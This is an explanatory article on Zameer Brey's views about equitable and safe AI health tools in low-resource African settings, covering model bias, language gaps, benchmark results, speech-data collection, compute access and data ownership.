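# Zameer Brey on the equity and safety of AI health tools in low-resource settings

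## Brey's role and central argument

Zameer Brey is a South African doctor who leads the Gates Foundation's work on the equitable and safe use of artificial intelligence (AI) in health and development. The foundation, an American philanthropy, funds research and health programmes, mostly for the benefit of people in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). LMICs are all countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold, including nearly all of Africa. Brey focuses on low-resource settings, where health care is short of staff, equipment, money, electricity or connectivity. A middle-income country can have both a well-equipped teaching hospital and many clinics that are short of these resources. In interviews and talks since 2023, Brey has argued that AI could greatly improve care in such clinics but could also widen the gap between their patients and everyone else.

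### Career and sources

Brey earned a medical degree, an MBA, a PhD in health systems and innovation and a Master of Law from the University of Cape Town, according to his official Gates Foundation biography, *Zameer Brey*. He has worked as a systems analyst and a manager, and sits on the board of Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town. He joined the foundation in 2015 and led its tuberculosis programme in South Africa until the spring of 2023. He then became the first head of technology diffusion in its global health division, according to *Gates Foundation's global health tech chief on the future of AI use* (Beasley, 2023), published by the development news outlet Devex.

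Technology diffusion is the spread of a new tool from its inventors to the people who could use it. Brey describes his job as "I just join dots," meaning that he starts from a community's problems and looks for tools that fit them. He still seems to be Deputy Director, Technology Diffusion, at the Gates Foundation. The foundation's *AI for Equity* page gave that title in November 2026, though only in the byline of a 2023 announcement.

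Apart from that short announcement, Brey has made the case in a few interviews, two podcasts and one conference panel, but not in a book or long essay. The quality of these sources is uneven. Devex edited its interview for length and clarity. The fullest account of Brey's reasoning is in Chisa's *Advancing Equality through AI and Cutting-Edge Technologies with Zameer Brey*, a podcast from mid-2023 with a rough transcript. The second podcast, The Africa HealthTech Podcast, was online by November 2024. The panel was a World Health Organization roundtable in New Delhi in February 2026. Its transcript, in Digital Watch's *Catalyzing Global Investment in AI for Health* (2026), includes remarks by the moderator under Brey's name, which are easy to mistake for Brey's own.

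Much of what is known about Brey's views on medicine and AI comes from an undated Exemplars News interview, *It's an understatement to say AI will be a game changer*. Brey mentions in it almost 50 grants that the Gates Foundation (2023) announced in August 2023, and the interview was online by 5 July 2025. Late 2023 is a more likely earliest date for the interview than August, because the grants paid for three-month projects and Brey describes what some grantees were "continuing to do". The AI models that Brey tried out for the interview are at least 17 months old, and companies have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

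Brey is also an official of a funder with a stake in these tools. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* that the foundation and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a $50 million pilot in African clinics in January 2026. By September the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI-focused efforts, according to Pollard (2026) in *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*. Someone in Brey's job has little professional reason to conclude that the tools should wait, though this does not make Brey wrong. The foundation's AI principles carry the name of its chief executive, Mark Suzman. Brey oversees work on them, but they are institutional policy and a poor guide to what Brey personally believes.

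### Why good intentions are not enough

Brey stated the central argument in the June 2023 Devex interview, telling Beasley that when people develop a technology without intention or regard to its context, "it deepens inequity, and it leaves the poor behind". This happens even when the developers mean well, because the tool does not benefit the people they meant it for.

This argument is not specific to AI, and Brey's years of work on tuberculosis explain much of it. He told Chisa that companies develop products somebody can pay for, and tuberculosis mainly affects the poor. He estimated that the disease kills an aeroplane full of people in South Africa every day, yet the only vaccine, BCG, is about a century old, has limited efficacy and protects only some age groups. When a good product exists, people with money tend to get it first. Brey's example was the COVID-19 vaccine in South Africa,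 which people with medical insurance received at five times the rate of uninsured people.

Brey called it "fatally flawed" to assume that people will come once a product is available. Even when a medicine is free, a South African living on a social grant may have to spend a fifth or a quarter of a month's income on transport to collect it. The foundation's teams were therefore thinking about delivering care at taxi ranks, post offices and shops.

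Brey makes two claims. The first is that if AI improves care in rich hospitals and does nothing for rural clinics, inequity grows even though no rural patient is worse off than before. The vaccine figures are evidence for that kind of harm. The second is that a badly fitted tool can hurt the patients it reaches, for example by giving wrong advice about a disease that was rare in its training data. Brey told Exemplars News that without data from the place of use, the result is "garbage in, garbage out". The history of vaccines cannot settle this second claim, which requires tests of the AI models themselves.

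### What a language model might do in a clinic

Brey mostly has in mind large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on a very large amount of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage, and training adjusts it slightly each time to improve its predictions. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Many LLMs now also accept photographs and speech.

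An LLM's answers depend on patterns in the written material people have fed it. In *The first principles guiding our work with AI* (2023), Suzman applied this point to poor countries, arguing that marginalised communities had little input into the models, so the patterns may be less accurate for them and errors more likely.

AI tools are attractive for clinics where a nurse or junior doctor may be the only trained person and seeing the nearest specialist takes a long journey and weeks of waiting. Brey's favourite example is cardiology. He told Exemplars News that some cardiologists believe nobody can identify a certain abnormal sound of heart failure before listening to 10,000 hearts. Few people in LMICs have that experience. Brey wants health workers to be able to hold a phone to a patient's chest, get a reading, and message the cardiologist with a suspected diagnosis. The cardiologist would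 still have a job and would save time. Brey added that "we're not there yet".

In Brey's most detailed example, which is hypothetical, a newly qualified doctor in rural Sudan sees a baby in respiratory distress and asks ChatGPT what to do. The first reply gives sound but general advice to check airway, breathing and circulation, then ask some specific questions. This is not enough for the baby, so ChatGPT prompts the doctor to list the equipment in the room. The doctor does not know what is there and sends a photograph. ChatGPT identifies a CPAP machine, which helps a patient breathe by supplying air under steady pressure. It then gives six steps for applying the machine, explains what to monitor, and provides a contact in case the baby's oxygen level keeps falling.

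Brey chose the case well, because the machine is already in the room and all that is missing is the knowledge of how to use it. Good advice helps much less where the machine is absent or broken. The coaching also requires power and a connection, and Brey knows how often those fail. He told Chisa about an interview on the bright future of AI during which his lights went out. The last step, saying whom to contact, depends most on context. The software needs current information about which hospital near that clinic can take a sick newborn that night, and general medical text will not contain it. The doctor who most needs the coaching is also the least able to notice if a step is wrong.

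### Bias and speed

Brey is nonetheless optimistic about AI. He told Exemplars News that calling it a game changer for global health was an understatement, and that the prospect of training health workers to do specialists' tasks kept him awake at night. In the same interview, he described image requests that had returned stereotyped pictures of health work in Africa, and concluded that "the bias is real". But he added, "I don't think that should be a reason why we slow down", and said developers should pay attention to the bias as they build.

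Brey had been a little more guarded in 2023, when he told Chisa he wanted "a level of caution" about how AI tools portray women and marginalised communities, and about the many African languages they handled badly. Even then, he advised starting to use the tools on well-chosen tasks and removing the biases along the way.

Others wanted more restraint. In November 2023 an editorial in *BMJ Global Health*, excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Gates Foundation’s new AI initiative*, attacked the foundation's programme. It warned that imposing AI tools on "already fragile and fragmented healthcare delivery systems" risked far more harm than good, and that LLMs would probably do less for equity than the foundation hoped. Trevor Mundel, the foundation's president of global health, raised a milder version of this worry in February 2026, when he told a panel in India that errors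 from hasty rollouts could destroy trust and set the whole field back. He urged donors to take "a reflective and slower approach", according to Devex's *Can we all get on the same page with AI?*.

Some of this disagreement comes from applying the word "slow" to different activities. Mundel and the editorial were discussing putting tools into health systems, while Brey's remark was about building them. In September 2026 Suzman told Pollard that work on data for neglected languages must go "full speed ahead", even as some large AI companies were calling for slower development of advanced models. His reason was that such data would be worth having even if AI stopped improving today. That is a good argument for quick work on data and testing, but not for quick use on patients. Brey's remark also leaves open how biased a tool would have to be before a clinic should do without it. Brey has since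 moved towards a stricter line on errors, calling in February 2026 for health AI with no risk of failure.

### What the foundation meant by "safe"

The foundation first had to explain what it meant by safety in the spring of 2023, when it invited proposals for projects using LLMs in LMICs. When Beasley asked what "safe approaches" meant, Brey said applicants had to have considered how safe and ethical their approach was, and had to make sure it would not compromise anyone's privacy or build on an existing bias.

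In its 2023 call, *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use*, the Gates Foundation asked projects to follow a "do no harm" principle and refused to consider any with a weak plan for validation. It also wanted local communities to set "their own thresholds for safe usage".

These rules covered how to run a small trial. The foundation set no maximum error rate and did not ask applicants to show that patients did better. That was reasonable for three-month proofs of concept, some of which involved drafting documents or analysing budgets, but it would be a weak standard for software that guides a doctor through treating a baby.

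With local thresholds, a district with no doctor might sensibly accept a tool that a city hospital would reject, because the district's alternative is no advice at all. But people could use the same reasoning to excuse giving poor patients a worse product, the outcome Brey warns against. Local thresholds are also hard to reconcile with a demand for zero risk everywhere.

### The principles of 2023 and 2026

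Suzman's six principles of 2023 were broader than the call. The first was to keep to the foundation's existing values. The foundation would treat low-income countries as partners in design as well as users. It would proceed responsibly, starting with a limited set of uses and expanding as evidence built up. It would regularly assess privacy and security, and obtain informed consent before collecting sensitive data. Equitable access would cover ownership, maintenance and support as well as distribution. For transparency, Suzman promised public records of all grants and as much data sharing as possible.

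The new version, the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI*, is dated 23 October 2026 and is again by Suzman. In 2023 he wrote that people in low-resource settings miss out mainly because they lack access to innovation, which makes the problem largely one of delivery. In 2026 he begins instead with control, arguing that the training data, the infrastructure and the markets that pay for AI are in a few wealthy countries, so the people who shape the technology are mostly those who have always been "first in line".

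The remedies in the opening are also institutional. Suzman wants data systems that show who is still missing out, stronger local capacity, governments that set their own priorities, and conditions in which private companies can reach more communities. Only the emphasis has changed, since co-design and ownership already appeared in 2023. The change brings the foundation's official language closer to what Brey had told Exemplars News by mid-2025 at the latest, that developers design for the Global North because the capital flows there, and that their models reflect the North because the data come from there.

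## How AI health tools fail African patients and languages

Brey's argument that AI models can mislead the patients they reach rests mostly on four examples. In the first two, Brey typed a request into a model and got a bad result. The third is a word that a chatbot for South African girls and women handled wrongly, and the fourth is the problem of people who cannot type. These examples are not systematic evidence, and Brey did not name the models in the first two, which are now old, or mention repeating either request. But the four problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

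### A missed case of tuberculosis

Brey told Exemplars News about giving a model a "very typical" case of a patient with both HIV and tuberculosis (TB). HIV weakens the immune system and makes TB much more likely, so doctors in southern Africa often see the two together. The model got the possible diagnoses, tests and treatment wrong. Brey thought a first-year medical student would have failed with those answers. Brey then added one word, a location, and the model "got 85% of the diagnosis on the first try".

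One word can matter this much because a diagnosis depends on both the symptoms and how common the disease is locally. The prior probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before anyone considers the symptoms, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating it.

All the numbers in this example are assumed. Suppose that 60% of clinic patients with TB have a long cough, night sweats and weight loss, and that 2% of other patients have the same symptoms. In a city where 1 in 1,000 clinic patients has TB, 10 out of 10,000 patients have the disease, and 6 of those 10 have the symptoms. About 200 of the other 9,990 also have them, so a patient with the symptoms has about a 3% chance of having TB (6 in 206). In a district where 1 in 20 clinic patients has TB, 500 out of 10,000 have the disease, and 300 of those 500 have the symptoms. So do 190 of the other 9,500, which makes the chance 61%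 (300 in 490). The symptoms multiply the odds of TB by 30 in both places, but the odds start at 1 to 999 in the city and 1 to 19 in the district.

If most of the medical cases in an LLM's training text come from rich countries, the LLM will tend to answer a case that doesn't mention a location in a way that suits a rich country.

Brey concluded from the case that "we need more data", but that does not really follow. If one word was enough, the model already had most of the relevant medical knowledge and lacked a fact about the patient. A developer could supply that fact by programming the software to add the clinic's district to every question. It is unclear what the 85% measured. LLMs can also give different answers to the same question, so a difference between one attempt without the location and one with it could be due to chance.

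Better tests do support the general idea. For *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*, Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024) wrote 52 descriptions of invented patients and ran each five times through Google's Gemini Ultra. The model named the right disease 46.8% of the time when given symptoms alone, and 61.5% of the time when given the full description, including location and risk factors. It did well on HIV and badly on TB. In *Benchmarking LLMs for global health*, Asiedu (2025) reported the same benefit from context with the newer Gemini 1.5.

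The 2024 researchers also changed the patients' location to San Francisco, and accuracy fell. Part of the drop is reasonable, since the diseases are rarer there and a good doctor would also suspect them less often. The lower accuracy would still be bad for a recent migrant whose record gives only a current address.

Smaller models may not use location sensibly. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, gave two small models the records of 284 people in Bangladesh and asked which of them had chronic kidney disease. They kept the 156 people whom both models had classified correctly, then changed only the country in the prompt. Qwen3 8B had identified all 65 people with the disease when the country was Bangladesh, but it found as few as 50 when the country was different. Mistral 7B's answers changed less. The changes did not follow how common the disease is in each country or how its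 health system works.

This design makes location look somewhat more harmful than it is, because every starting answer was right and any change had to be an error. But a country's name led to errors in up to 15 of 65 diagnoses, which is a good reason to test the location fix on each model before relying on it.

### The white health worker

Brey also asked a model for an image of a community health worker in Africa and got a white man wearing gloves. Brey had never seen a white male community health worker there. A request for an image of the world's top decision makers on a field visit to Africa produced a group all wearing dress shirts, blue blazers and ties.

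Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and they produce what usually goes with the words in the request. If many captioned photographs of health work in Africa show foreign volunteers, a generator will tend to draw one. This is a plausible explanation of Brey's picture, though one picture cannot show how often the error happens.

This harm affects posters, training materials and people's idea of who a health worker is. It does not follow that text models also diagnose Black patients less well. When Asiedu and colleagues changed the stated race or gender of their invented patients, accuracy did not change significantly, although a test with 52 basic cases could miss a small difference.

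### The word the chatbot missed

*Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) provides the third example. A Gates Foundation grantee in South Africa was developing an HIV chatbot for adolescent girls and women. The developers found that LLMs did not recognise a common word for a sexually transmitted disease in men. Brey worried that users might have received wrong or irrelevant answers, though no such harm was recorded.

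In this case, the model's medical knowledge may have been sound. A model could know the medical facts about gonorrhoea and still fail a girl who uses her friends' word for it. Such words are often slang, which people say more than they write, and LLMs learn mainly from writing. There is also far less writing in African languages for them to learn from. A funder told Cheney about a study that found more than 2,500 times as much online data in English as in all of Africa's local languages combined.

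The tokeniser, a program that cuts text into pieces called tokens before an LLM processes it, adds to the problem. Common English words usually stay whole because they appear often in the text developers use to build the tokeniser. *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI* (Ajao, 2026) gives the example of "I bought a black cap", which becomes five tokens, one for each word. The same sentence in Yorùbá, a Nigerian language, also has five words but becomes seven tokens, because the words for "cap" and "black" each split in two. Accents also matter, because without them the Yorùbá words for "hand" (ọwọ́) and "money" (owó) look identical.

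A model can learn to handle words split by a tokeniser if it is trained on enough of them, so the shortage of text is probably the bigger obstacle. Ajao's paper argues a position and does not measure how many medical errors tokenisers cause.

Brey added that users will lose trust in models that are not useful to them. For *Nteasee*, Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 672 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa, and only 33% said they would still use an AI tool that was less accurate for some group. The survey was online, in English and limited to people with at least a secondary education, so it left out many of the people Brey has in mind.

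Brey understated the number of languages in the world when he told Exemplars News that there are "2,000 languages globally". There are about 7,000, with more than 2,000 in Africa alone, so the shortage of languages in AI models is worse than his figure suggests.

### Speaking instead of typing

Where literacy is low, Brey told Exemplars News, "we can't always expect people to type", so tools must work by voice. Usually, one program turns the recording into text, another may translate the text, and an LLM then analyses the medical content. In the Rwandan trial described in PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, a phone records the consultation and software transcribes it for the LLM. If the transcript turns "no fever" into "fever", the LLM may reason correctly but about a symptom the patient doesn't have.

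Engineers measure such mistakes by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. Chair (2026), in *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, estimates that 500 hours of recorded speech in a language are enough to bring the rate close to 10%. Chair leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which is collecting that much speech in each of 50 languages. At 10%, a patient's 40-word account of an illness would contain about four errors. All four might be harmless, or one might be the name of a drug, but the word error rate counts every error equally. It is also hard to tell from the estimate how accurate the software would be in a crowded, noisy clinic.

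Even the best study of spoken questions from African health workers, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), does not show how much these errors matter. The researchers had 101 Rwandan community health workers record 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and told them to find a quiet place and check the microphone. Nurses then rejected 1,534 questions, some because the recording was inaudible and others because details were missing. Linguists corrected the transcripts of the rest before any LLM received them. A tool in real use would have to handle the rejected questions too, without linguists to correct the transcripts. Of Brey's four concerns, this one has the least evidence either way.

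### Exam questions in African languages

There is much more evidence on written questions. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models on medical questions in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yorùbá and Zulu. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 77% across all 12. Nearly every model did markedly worse in the four African languages than in the questions' original language. The researchers think the likely causes are too little training text, poorly fitted tokenisers and a shortage of medical writing in these languages.

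Software translated those questions, and experts checked only samples, so some of the low scores may reflect bad translations. To address this, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had two bilingual medical experts review every translated question in *HealMed*, which tested 14 models in nine languages, two of them African. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for six of the models across six sets of questions, about 600 questions per language.

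| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 83 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 | 85 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 59 | 48 |
| MedGemma-27B | 77 | 61 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77 | 45 | 26 |

The first three are proprietary models, which run on their owners' servers. They score nearly as well in Swahili as in English. In Zulu, the five proprietary models that *HealMed* tested scored 6 to 13 points below their English results. The paper's headline gap between languages with plenty of digital text and those with little is smaller, at 1.9 to 5.5 points, but the second group includes Thai, in which the models did well.

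The last three are open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They have by far the larger gaps, yet a clinic with a poor connection, or a health ministry that wants to keep its data in the country, might well prefer one of them. MedGemma has a large gap despite its medical training. But some of the very low scores may not be medical failures. Qwen2.5 got 9% on one set of Zulu multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to reply with a single letter as the Zulu instructions asked.

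*HealMed* also includes questions that call for a written answer. GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 out of 5 in the languages with plenty of text and 4.35 in the others. Across the ten models tested on these questions, half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms. Under 3% of answers in every language group gave stereotyped or demographically unsuitable advice.

These scores deserve less trust than the multiple-choice results because another LLM assigned them, and the researchers never compared its marks with experts' in Swahili or Zulu. In *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of answers to Rwandan health workers' questions, the best AI judge matched human clinicians on only four of eleven criteria. The AI judges performed substantially worse on text in Kinyarwanda.

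It is hard to say how fast the gap with English is closing. Today's leading proprietary models do far better than older open ones in Swahili and Zulu. But in *HealMed*, o4-mini, a proprietary model from 2025, scored about 10 points lower in Zulu than in English, as did the newer Claude Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.4 scored about 6 points lower. For the best models, the gap is already small in Swahili and moderate in Zulu. *HealMed* did not cover Wolof or Yorùbá, which Yang and colleagues found difficult for every model, and nearly all of Africa's other languages have no comparable test.

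### Questions from African health workers

An American exam question translated into Zulu tests how well an AI tool handles Zulu, but not how well it handles medicine as practised in KwaZulu-Natal. AfriMed-QA comes closer to testing local medicine, with about 15,000 questions from more than 60 African medical schools, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026). Its questions are in English, however, so it does not test performance in African languages.

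The Rwandan study covers both, and its results are the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading of Brey's examples. Rutunda and colleagues gave the health workers' questions to five LLMs and to local doctors and nurses. Experts rated 506 sets of answers on 11 criteria, including understanding of the local context. All five models beat the clinicians on every criterion. Gemini 2 averaged 4.56 out of 5 in English and scored 0.83 points higher than the doctors. The models scored only 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda, apart from Meditron, a medical model whose Kinyarwanda answers were unusable.

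These models were already old when the study appeared in February 2026, so weak medical knowledge is not the main obstacle for questions like these. But the raters seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' short ones, which lost marks mostly for leaving things out. The health workers had also learned to include the patient's age, symptoms and history, context that Brey's TB prompt lacked. Only trials in clinics can show whether good answers make patients healthier.

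Attempts to retrain models support Brey's call for more data better than the TB case does. Yang and colleagues further trained small open models on medical questions in all 12 languages they studied. Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 44% to 62%, and the largest gain in a language with little available text was more than threefold. Most of the training material was translated from existing medical questions, so it taught the models more about the languages than about local medicine.

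The Nigerian organisation HelpMum used material closer to what Brey has in mind. It trained a Llama model on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*). Two Nigerian doctors rated the trained model's answers to 100 questions 4.9% higher overall than the original model's. The gain was modest, and HelpMum was testing its own product.

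## Local data, local developers and access to computing power

If AI tools fail African patients partly because developers had too little material from Africa, the obvious remedy is to supply more. Brey wants data from the places where people will use the tools, developers who live there, and affordable access to the chips and cloud services needed to train and run AI models.

### A shared corpus

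A corpus is a body of text or recorded speech that developers use to train or test a language model. Brey told Cheney in February 2025 that the foundation was trying to collect the vocabulary specific to areas such as HIV, reproductive health and small-scale farming. He said the resulting corpus would be "a global good", open to anyone building a model. A corpus on HIV should include the slang word that the South African chatbot missed.

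At a summit in Paris that month, a group of donors including the foundation pledged $10 million for African languages. Brey called this a starting point and said it would take $50 million over four years to "unlock the language capability" of about 40 languages. That is about $1.25 million per language, or a little over $300,000 a year.

African Next Voices, a project led by teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, looks far cheaper. It collected 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Africanews (2025) put the Gates Foundation's grant at $2.2 million, or about $122,000 per language and $244 per hour of speech.

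The total cost was probably higher than $2.2 million. Meta also contributed money, and Cheney reported separate foundation grants to the three lead institutions, so the $2.2 million may not include all of those grants. The papers on the Kenyan and South African recordings list the funders but not the amounts.

The two sums also cover different work, since African Next Voices paid for recordings and transcripts, while the donors in Paris wanted models and applications too. Brey did not say what counts as unlocking a language. But the hourly figure supports Brey's remark to Cheney that collecting and annotating hundreds of thousands of hours for every language would be too expensive. At $244 an hour, 100,000 hours in one language would cost about $24 million, roughly half the budget for all 40 languages.

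### What a few hundred hours can do

Speech software improves a lot with far less. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the South African recordings, about 3,000 hours in seven languages. In the paper's tests, training OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on these recordings cut its word error rate in Setswana from 223% to 13%. The rate was above 100% before training because Whisper was adding words that nobody had said.

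The kind of recording matters as well as the amount. When the researchers trained Whisper on an older South African corpus of people reading aloud, it got 14% of words wrong on similar recordings but 71% wrong on the new ones, which include spontaneous speech. When they trained it on the new recordings, it got 24% wrong on those and 29% wrong on the old ones. This is good evidence for Brey's view that data should resemble the conditions of use.

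The researchers also varied the number of hours. The table gives the word error rate, in per cent, for four of the languages.

| Language | 50 hours | 150 hours | 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 40 | 26 | 24 |
| isiZulu | 32 | 23 | 23 |
| Xitsonga | 25 | 17 | 13 |
| Tshivenda | 18 | 14 | 14 |

In all four languages, most of the gain came in the first 150 hours, although Xitsonga still improved noticeably after that. The software went through each set of recordings once, so more hours also meant more training, and the table may overstate the benefit of the extra data. For a donor with a fixed budget, these results favour recording more languages over recording a few at great length.

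A general speech corpus is still a poor substitute for the one Brey described. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 hours of speech from Kenya, of which 37% concern farming and food and only 8% health care. Local consultants helped the team handle taboos around health, and the South African team told speakers to avoid personal content. These precautions were sensible, but they make the recordings less likely to contain teenagers' words for sexually transmitted diseases.

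The speakers also differ from the patients Brey worries about most. In Kenya, 64% had some tertiary education, and under 3% had only primary schooling. The data therefore include few of the people least able to type, even though the data are meant to let them speak instead.

### Local developers and co-design

Brey cites the foundation's 2023 call for projects using LLMs as evidence that LMICs have enough capable developers. The call drew 1,334 applications in 14 days, and Brey told Exemplars News that this had dispelled the myth that LMICs "are not ready for AI". Brey told Chisa that more than 500 of the applications came from Africa and that applicants chose which local problem to work on.

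The Gates Foundation had planned 30 grants but made nearly 50, worth up to $100,000 each and $5 million in total. It said the recipients were in 17 countries, ten of them in Africa. Three-quarters of the recipients had never received money from the foundation before.

The number of applications mainly shows how many people wanted a grant. Brey's estimate that at least 100 proposals were of really high quality is better evidence of ability, although reviewers spent only about 600 hours on all the applications, or 27 minutes on each. A good proposal also doesn't show that a team is ready to run a project for years. Brey told Chisa that Africa has only as many software engineers as California, and that just 7% of South African children have reliable internet access.

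Co-design means building a tool with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Published results showing what it changed in the 2023 projects are hard to find. The Guardian Nigeria's *Gates Foundation picks Nigerian, 49 other global health, devt projects* repeated the foundation's statement that some tools had "proven beneficial" to rural women in Nigeria, who got financial advice by voice. But the foundation said this when it announced the grants, before the funded work could have produced results. Brey told Chisa that three months was too short for a robust test.

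Think Global Health describes AirQo, an air-quality system from Makerere University in Uganda. Its developers built monitors to withstand local weather and put some on motorcycle taxis to measure pollution across more of Kampala. They also held meetings in local languages about the causes of pollution. The South African speech team had native speakers write the questions for spontaneous speech in their own languages, so nobody had to translate them from English.

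In Kenya, the recording app did not run reliably on older, cheaper phones, which excluded some volunteers. Many people were also uneasy about giving their ID and phone numbers, so the team recruited through respected local figures. A health tool could easily face both problems, and developers working far away might not discover them until after launch.

### "A GAVI for compute"

Brey told Exemplars News that several researchers had come to the foundation "pleading for access to compute". Suppliers had told researchers there was a long queue for chips. Some could not even rent computers over the internet, because they lacked the right credit card or foreign currency, or because providers were not interested in their markets. Brey compared this to COVID-19 vaccines, which went first to those who could pay most, and suggested "a GAVI for compute" that would lower the price and share the supply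 more equally. The foundation was considering the idea, but Brey gave no design or budget.

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, combines donors' money with contributions from lower-income countries, and UNICEF buys most of the vaccines. A small country ordering alone has little bargaining power, and a manufacturer cannot be sure it will order again. A combined order covers tens of millions of children over several years, so the manufacturer can build a large factory, spread its fixed costs over many doses and still make money at a low price per dose.

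Part of this would also apply to compute. A joint buyer with a dollar account and one large contract would avoid the problems with cards and currencies. It could combine orders too small to interest a provider, then allocate computing time by research merit.

Lower prices would be harder to get for computing power than for vaccines. An extra dose of an established vaccine costs little to make, but when chips are scarce, a provider that sells an hour cheaply to a researcher in Kampala gives up a full-price sale. African researchers' combined demand is also tiny compared with that of the big technology companies. Gavi can estimate how many doses it needs from the number of births, but nobody can say how much computing power a country needs. Chips also become outdated within years.

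The pandemic showed the limits of joint buying. Gavi helped run COVAX, a scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines jointly, but rich countries signed their own contracts for most of the early doses and COVAX had to wait. Joint buying works best when a large order leads manufacturers to produce more, and it helps much less in a shortage such as the one Brey described.

The price of using a model of a given ability has also fallen very fast since Brey made the proposal. This weakens the case for the proposal when a tool just sends a health worker's questions to an existing model, because the cost per question will often be small compared with the cost of phones, data connections and training.

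The case is stronger for people who train models. Marivate and colleagues had two high-end graphics processors, and said limited compute made them stop training before the models had fully converged. They could not test many settings or train at length on individual languages. But a shortage on this scale calls for small grants of computer time, and a global alliance would be a needlessly complicated way to provide them.

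Cheap cloud services would also leave African researchers dependent on foreign companies. Think Global Health argues that funders should instead pay for computers housed in African institutions. Those would be harder for a foreign company to withdraw, but somebody would have to power, repair and update them. It seems sensible to use both, renting cloud time for occasional large training runs and using local machines for everyday research and sensitive health data.

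### The foundation's commitments in 2026

The foundation has since committed far larger sums to AI, though Brey's role in these decisions is unclear. Its pilot with OpenAI, Horizon1000, is meant to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, Cullinan reported. The pilot's $50 million comes to $50,000 per clinic and includes technology and technical support as well as funding. The pilot starts in Rwanda, where about 97% of people have internet coverage, before moving to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, warned that many African clinics have no internet connection and some have no power.

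The Gates Foundation also lists a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bishop (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* that the $1 billion the foundation promised in September is a minimum for the next two years and will go to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. It isn't clear whether the $1 billion includes the earlier partnerships, so the figures should not be added together. Suzman told Bishop that efficiency gains from AI cannot make up for the billions governments have cut from global health.

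A week later the foundation launched a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. AI models now work poorly in the languages of 3.4 billion people, and the partners want those people to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The partners plan to produce openly licensed data, benchmarks and working tools, with safeguards for privacy and consent.

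This is close to the shared corpus Brey described in 2025, on a much larger scale. But the partners announced no joint budget and left the coalition's structure and governance to be decided over the following year. A secretariat will track each partner's promises, according to *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026). "Able to use" is also a vague target, since a model that answers in Wolof but gets a third of the medical questions wrong could meet it.

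### Who gains from open data

Uyi Stewart of Data.org, a non-profit that promotes data science for social good, raised the main objection. He told Cheney that without trained AI specialists in Africa, large technology companies would be the main users of African language data, and local communities would see little benefit.

At least one large company has already used such work. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) lists African Next Voices among the partner-created data for Meta's speech recogniser, which covers more than 1,600 languages. But Meta had helped pay for the recordings, and it released the recogniser as open source, so African developers can use it too.

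The objection applies better to a company that trains a closed product on the recordings and sells it. The Kenyan and South African teams both chose the CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows this as long as the company credits the source. Kenyan speakers received $16 for each hour of speech that passed the checks. The project set its pay above the minimum wage, but the licence gives speakers no share of later profits. Both teams also published rules against misuse, such as surveillance or voice cloning. It is doubtful how far these rules bind anyone, since CC BY permits use for any purpose.

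Brey would probably count big companies' use of the data as a success. He told Cheney that the work would go faster and achieve more if the companies really embraced it, and the foundation had been pressing Microsoft, OpenAI and Google to cover more languages. This makes sense for patients. Proprietary models gave the best medical answers in Swahili and Zulu, so keeping data from their makers could make the tools worse for the people who supplied it.

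Critics reply that better tools do not settle who should control the data. Melissa Omino, who directs an intellectual property centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, told a 2025 panel that "ownership and consent are two completely different things". In her view, a community that only consents remains a source of data, when it should be a partner that decides what benefits it wants in return. Deshni Govender, a South African specialist in law and technology, added that data is also extracted within African countries under the guise of open collaboration. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025) summarizes the discussion.

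Local ownership does not fully answer either point. According to IT-Online, African institutions own the speech data in WAXAL, a project in which Google's experts advised the collectors. But a university's ownership gives no direct power to the villagers it recorded.

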